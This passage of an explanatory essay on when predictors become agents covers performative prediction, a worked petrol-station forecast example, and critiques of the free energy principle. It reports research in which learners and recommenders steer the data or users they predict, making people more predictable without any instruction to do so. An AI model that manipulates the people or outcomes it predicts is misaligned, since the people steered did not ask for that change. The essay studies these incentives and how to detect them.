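| Before tuning | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 |

The paper's headline gains of 10.0 percentage points over GRPO and 5.1 over PPO are for the larger model. On the 2023 AMC problems, the smaller model scored lower with FlowRL (54.5%) than with each of the other methods (over 63%). When GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of solutions to competition problems, FlowRL's score was nearly double PPO's.

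These results don't isolate the effect of matching a distribution, because KL-penalised reward training already has a target of the same form. FlowRL also changes its target in two ways. It standardises rewards within each group of eight answers, so a correct answer has a reward of 1 if half of the group is correct and about 2.6 if no other answer is. It also divides the log probabilities by the length of the answer to keep the gradients stable. The error is then zero only if

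ln [Q(x) / Q_0(x)] = length × (15r − ln Z).

For an answer of 1,000 tokens, this multiplies the effect of the reward by 1,000 compared with the starting target.

The algorithm also relied on reweighting samples from earlier versions of the model. Without this, the smaller model's average fell to 26.7%, below both PPO and GRPO. Testing distribution matching itself would require giving every algorithm the same rewards, reference model and β, then measuring how close each came to the same Q*.

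## When does a predictor count as an agent?

The forecaster at the weather station could not change the weather, so improving the model was the only way to reduce its error. Many forecasts do influence what they describe. Suppose a website publishes the probability θ that a town's petrol station will run dry in the coming week. Drivers who see a high figure fill their tanks early, so the station runs dry with probability

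p(θ) = 0.05 + 0.9θ.

The website's log loss is the average surprise of the outcomes under its own forecast:

L(θ) = −p(θ) ln θ − [1 − p(θ)] ln(1 − θ).

Here θ determines how surprising each outcome is, as in any model, but it also changes how often each outcome occurs, as a policy does.

### Fitting and steering

Let P_θ be the distribution of outcomes that follows from publishing the forecast Q_θ. The loss is then −Σ P_θ(x) ln Q_θ(x), and the product rule splits its gradient into two terms:

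∇L(θ) = −Σ P_θ(x) ∇ ln Q_θ(x) − Σ ∇P_θ(x) ln Q_θ(x).

Following the fitting term, on the left, improves the forecast while treating the outcomes as fixed data. Following the steering term, on the right, changes the world so that outcomes the forecast already makes unsurprising happen more often, and only this is action. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) point out in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* that ordinary retraining follows only the fitting term.

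For the website, the terms are

fitting: [θ − p(θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)]

steering: −0.9 ln [θ / (1 − θ)].

At θ = 0.8 the station runs dry 77% of the time. The fitting term is +0.19, which lowers the forecast towards 0.77. The steering term is −1.25, which raises the forecast, because more panic would make the weeks easier to predict.

If a website refits its forecast to each new batch of weeks, the forecast moves from 0.8 to 0.77, then to 0.743, and reaches 0.605 after ten rounds. The gap from 0.5 shrinks by a tenth each round, so the forecast settles at 0.5. A website that minimises the full loss ends up with a different forecast.

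| | Refitting | Minimising the full loss |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.5 | 0.987 |
| Actual frequency | 0.5 | 0.939 |
| Entropy of the outcome | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| KL(actual \|\| forecast) | 0 | 0.05 |
| Log loss | 0.69 | 0.28 |

The steering website's forecast of 0.987 is slightly wrong, but it makes the town much more predictable. If the website corrected the forecast to 0.939, fewer drivers would panic, the frequency of shortages would fall to 0.895 and the loss would rise to 0.35. A forecast of 0.013 has the same loss as 0.987, although the station then runs dry in only 6% of weeks. The website therefore steers toward a predictable outcome, whether that is a shortage or a full tank, much like the agent in the dark room.

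### Performative prediction

Economists noticed the problem long before machine-learning researchers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. But in 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, depends continuously on the published forecast, at least one forecast comes true after publication. For the website, that forecast is 0.5.

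*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) brought into machine learning the idea that predictions can change the outcomes they predict. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that results from deploying it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is tested on the data from its own deployment. Repeatedly refitting a model to the data it produces leads to a stable model if the process converges, while minimising a loss that includes the model's effect on the data leads to an optimal one.

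Their own example is milder than the petrol station. A coin's chance of heads depends on a visible feature and on the forecast. For one choice of constants, when the feature is present, the stable forecast is 0.75, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 0.83, which raises the frequency of heads to 77% and lowers the squared error only slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges if the loss is sufficiently curved and smooth and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. They also show that stable and optimal models are then close to each other, though how close depends on the strength of the response. If the website used squared error instead of log loss, it would meet the conditions for convergence. Refitting would still settle at 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1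 have the lowest error, 0.05.

A stable model can therefore perform badly without any sign of it in the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its data and still make predictions that no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a predictor had no effect on what it predicted.

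Steering is also hard to discover from existing data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the loss of a new model into its loss on current data and the change caused by shifting the data. If the website currently publishes 0.5, a forecast of 0.987 has a loss of 2.19 on the existing records. Publishing that forecast would reduce the loss by 1.91, but the existing records don't show this.

Finding the steering term requires publishing different forecasts and observing how people respond. Izzo and colleagues compare the data from several successive models to estimate how the distribution moves, then add this estimate to the usual gradient. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) describes a method that deliberately perturbs the model and collects data under each version. These researchers have to build steering into their algorithms because ordinary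 fitting leaves it out. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the field looks for models that work well on the distribution they induce. This criterion does not measure whether the people in that distribution would welcome the change.

A predictor cannot always gain from its influence on what it predicts. Traffic forecasts, for example, can be self-negating, because drivers avoid roads they expect to be busy. If the petrol station example worked this way, with p(θ) = 0.95 − 0.9θ, a forecast of 0.5 would be both stable and optimal.

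### Do learners exploit their influence?

A predictor can also steer without being designed to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender that predicts what users will click. It can improve its predictions or change its users until they are easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learning algorithm would learn to respond to the incentive, and pursued if the learner does respond to it.

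One test of this used a deliberately simple prediction problem. The learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean 0, so predicting 0 ordinarily minimizes the expected squared error. But if its prediction for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other number becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Raising the prediction to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error at the next step.

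Ordinary gradient descent passed the test, almost never giving up accuracy now for easier predictions later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this addition, the learners often failed the test, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The loss function was the same, but the selection process kept learners whose past predictions had made their present task easier.

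The same thing would happen with several copies of the petrol website, each in its own town. Refitting would pull every forecast towards 0.5. But a website that forecasts 0.8 has a loss of 0.54 and one that forecasts 0.6 has a loss of 0.68, so an owner who kept copying the website with the lower loss would move the population's forecasts away from 0.5.

Krueger and colleagues' other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next one by a point, so an agent that maximizes only its current reward should defect. Population-based training again made agents cooperate. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes produced cooperation without any outer selection. In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time, although its discount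 factor gave future rewards no weight.

This happened because an agent that usually repeats its last move tends to cooperate after cooperating, when rewards are higher. Cooperation is therefore correlated with higher rewards and looks better than it is. The agent is treating its own action as evidence, as in the example with the prize and the frog, and this error makes a short-sighted learner behave as if it were planning ahead.

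Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a learner that makes its current environment easier benefits a competitor. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its original level, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and replacement was very frequent.

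It didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed the audience faster and further. When compared at equal accuracy, it changed the audience more only above 60% accuracy, so weak learners may look safe when stronger ones are not. The simulated users were designed to change in these ways, so the experiment shows that training can exploit such effects but doesn't measure how strong they are in real services.

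### Language models and the open loop

One influential account treats language models as simulators. A simulator continues a text as the process that produced it would, and can imitate characters who have goals without having those goals itself. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, accept most of this account but reject its assumption that the model does not act on the world. They argue that a simulator is much the same as the generative model in active inference, and that training on text corresponds to perception.

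The model's output corresponds to action. People publish it on web pages, follow its plans and pick up its ways of explaining things, and other programs use it. Some of these effects reach the text that developers use to train later models. But when Kulveit and Hadshar wrote, the effects took a long time to get there, so they described the loop from action back to perception as open.

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) list three ways a model's outputs can feed back into training, from the loosest loop to the tightest. Developers can train the next model on text that includes the old model's output, fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or update it continuously while people use it. They expected commercial pressure to push developers toward tighter loops, since a model that learns from current data is more useful.

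Kulveit and colleagues also predicted that models would become more self-aware as the loop tightened. Someone watching feeds from dozens of security cameras could find themselves on the screens by waving a hand. A language model has more trouble identifying itself because its own words appear in its input and look the same as everyone else's. They compare this to delusions of control, in which people cannot distinguish their own actions from outside influences, and suggest marking the model's words separately from the user's.

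Giovanni Pezzulo and his colleagues objected that living things learn their models through purposeful interaction with their surroundings, and that this gives their knowledge meaning and makes outcomes matter to them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this is a difference of degree, which faster feedback could mostly remove. Faster feedback would give a model experience of its own effects without necessarily making any outcome matter to it, since the petrol website can have constant feedback and still have no preference between shortage and plenty. Kulveit and Hadshar themselves note that active inference usually describes humans as having "fixed priors" that work like wants, and the simulator account has no equivalent.

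The two works also differ on what a closed loop would do. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine a model that finds a very good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next round of training reinforces the computation that produced it. Kulveit and Hadshar stress that this doesn't require the model to want anything. *Predictive Minds* says that minimising prediction error would by itself create "a drive to modify the world".

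The split gradient supports the cautious version. Training a new model on text that includes the old model's output is a form of refitting, so it follows only the fitting term, but it can still preserve the old model's habits. If drivers ignored the petrol website, one refit would remove any error in its forecast, but because they respond to it, 35% of the initial gap remains after ten rounds.

A stronger response can make the gap grow. Suppose the frequency is 0.5 + 1.2(θ − 0.5), limited to between 0.05 and 0.95. Refitting then raises a forecast of 0.6 to 0.95 in nine rounds, and the log loss falls to 0.20. The forecast and the frequency have pushed each other to an extreme, as in the story of the formula, although no training step favoured influencing the outcome.

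Training can produce a drive only if it credits a model for the effects of its own output. Choosing between models by how well they predict new web pages would give little such credit, because all the candidates would face the same web and one model's influence on it would help its competitors too, as in context swapping. Training on conversations is different, because what a user says next depends on what that model has just said.

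By 2026, developers had closed much of the loop from a model's outputs to its later inputs within a single task. Language models search the web, run programs, read the results and change their approach, usually without any change to their weights. Developers also train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on the results of the model's actions. This training deliberately includes the steering term, but it steers towards a specified reward, as in the previous section, and not towards predictable text. The effects of public use still feed back into predictive training mainly through later models and rounds of tuning, and developers rarely update a large general-purpose model continuously. The agency of current systems is therefore weak evidence that prediction alone would produce agency.

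### Matching a target after the fact

Even if a system acts, observing that its outcomes match a preferred distribution P* isn't enough to show that it pursues P*. Hafner and colleagues concede that the KL divergence can describe any system that has settled down, "trivially by choosing its actual distribution as the target". For example, a boulder at the bottom of a valley has zero divergence from a target in which boulders lie at the bottom of valleys, and a room with a broken boiler that stays at 17 degrees has zero divergence from a target of 17 degrees.

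The free energy principle faces a similar difficulty in its most general form. In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston argued that any system that has a Markov blanket and keeps its statistical character over time will appear to infer the state of its surroundings and act to preserve itself. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside from the inside. For an animal, the blanket would consist of its senses and means of acting.

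The argument defines surprise relative to the system's long-run distribution. States that the system often occupies are therefore unsurprising by definition, and a system that keeps returning to them appears to be reducing its surprise. This is the same trivial target as before, plus a claim about inference. Suppose two rooms share a wall, and each room's temperature varies independently around the temperature of the wall. For any given wall temperature, the two rooms have the same average temperature. One could say that each room represents the other, but this description would add little to our understanding of the rooms.

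Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) also challenged the mathematics in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. They showed that different papers defined Markov blankets in non-equivalent ways, and they gave counterexamples to the original result. They argued that even where the result holds, it doesn't sufficiently justify the interpretation as Bayesian inference, though they did not rule out the general idea. Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied the same year in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*. They treated the criticisms as observations about an early formulation, and discussed which connections between variables are compatible with a blanket and when the inference is exact or approximate.

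In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined simple linear systems with noise and found that the required conditions hold only for a very narrow range of parameters, which excludes the asymmetries between perception and action typical of living things. They also objected that the argument wrongly equates how a system's average state changes with the average of how its states change. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023), by Friston and colleagues, restates the principle in terms of the paths systems take. It also distinguishes a class of systems that one can describe as inferring their own actions, and narrows the earlier claim considerably by suggesting that only this class may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour.

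Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the mathematics alone doesn't justify treating Markov blankets as real boundaries between organisms and their surroundings, as Friston and others do. Statisticians originally used Markov blankets as a feature of a model, to work out which variables they could ignore. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston replied in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022) that the free energy principle is a modelling theory for systems that look as though they model their surroundings, so using it doesn't confuse a model with reality. This defends the principle as a description, but if every suitable system fits the description, the fit can't be evidence that a particular system pursues a goal.

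### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit does qualify, since it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

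To apply this idea to the petrol station, suppose three websites each publish a forecast. The first refits its forecast to past data, the second minimises the full loss, and the third chooses its forecast to make the station run dry in exactly 90% of weeks, perhaps because the website's owner sells petrol cans. The table shows the forecast each website settles on for different responses by drivers.

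| | Drivers follow the forecast: p = 0.05 + 0.9θ | Drivers do the opposite: p = 0.95 − 0.9θ | Drivers ignore it: p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refits to data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimises full loss | 0.987 or 0.013 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Matches P* = (0.9, 0.1) | 0.944 | 0.056 | no preference |

In the first column, the website that minimises the full loss and the one that matches P* could look alike, since both may publish a high forecast and produce frequent shortages. They behave differently when the drivers' response is reversed. The website that matches P* then reverses its forecast and keeps the shortage frequency at 90%, while the other can no longer reduce its loss by steering that frequency. The refitting website publishes 0.5 in every case.

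This also addresses the problem of the trivial target, because an observer who chooses P* to match the outcomes in the first column must then predict what happens in the second. The prediction is correct only if the system changes its actions to restore the same outcomes. Neither a boulder nor the room with the broken boiler does this.

The comparison has to change the forecast's influence but not the frequency at which the refitting website has settled. Suppose the frequency is p = 0.08 + 0.9θ, where θ is the forecast, so this website settles at 0.8. If drivers began to ignore the forecast and the frequency dropped to 0.08, the website would publish 0.08 too, but only because it follows the data. If the frequency instead stayed at 0.8, the website would not change its forecast.

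Kenton and colleagues' formal test is broader than this comparison. A system passes if it has a variable that adapts to some later outcome and would stop adapting if it no longer affected anything. A forecast affects its own score as well as the event, so even the refitting website, taken together with its training process, could count as an agent whose goal is a good score. Kenton and colleagues similarly classify the reward-predicting critic in an actor-critic system as an agent whose utility is accuracy. Because a predictor can pass the test without trying to influence what it predicts, it is important to separate its effect on the event from its effect on the score.

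Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where one draws its boundary. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold. The thermostat alone isn't an agent on this definition, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently for such a heater. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which no longer adapt once training ends. A language model with fixed weights is a less clear case, because an experimenter can tell it about a change in words, as with a person. For example, the experimenter could tell the model whether anyone will see its forecast and how readers will respond. If its forecasts became extreme only when readers would make them come true, that would be evidence of steering.

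A system may still have an incentive to influence an event that its objective leaves out. Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed that recommenders maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that they would gain nothing from changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often fit such models to past clicks, which already reflect how recommendations changed people. If people began to respond differently to recommendations, the fitted model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By the causal test, the system may still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

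MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues' method gives only a yes-or-no answer and requires someone to label in advance which variables describe mechanisms. They propose measuring, on a graded scale, how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. If cheese is equally likely to be on the left or right, a mouse that goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always does scores 0.69. A system scores zero for any utility that it can't affect.

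The measure needs varied situations to be informative. Suppose a website can publish only 0.5 or 0.99, and its utility is minus its log loss. In a town where drivers follow the forecast, a website that always publishes 0.99 scores the maximum of 0.69, and so does one that always publishes 0.5, because the measure scores reliably bad performance as highly as reliably good performance. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that one could give systems that reliably do badly a negative score.

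The difference becomes clear if we add a second, equally common town where drivers ignore the forecast. A website that publishes 0.99 in the first town and 0.5 in the second still scores 0.69. One that publishes 0.5 in both scores only 0.14, because its behaviour now only partly matches what we would expect from a system trying to reduce its full loss.
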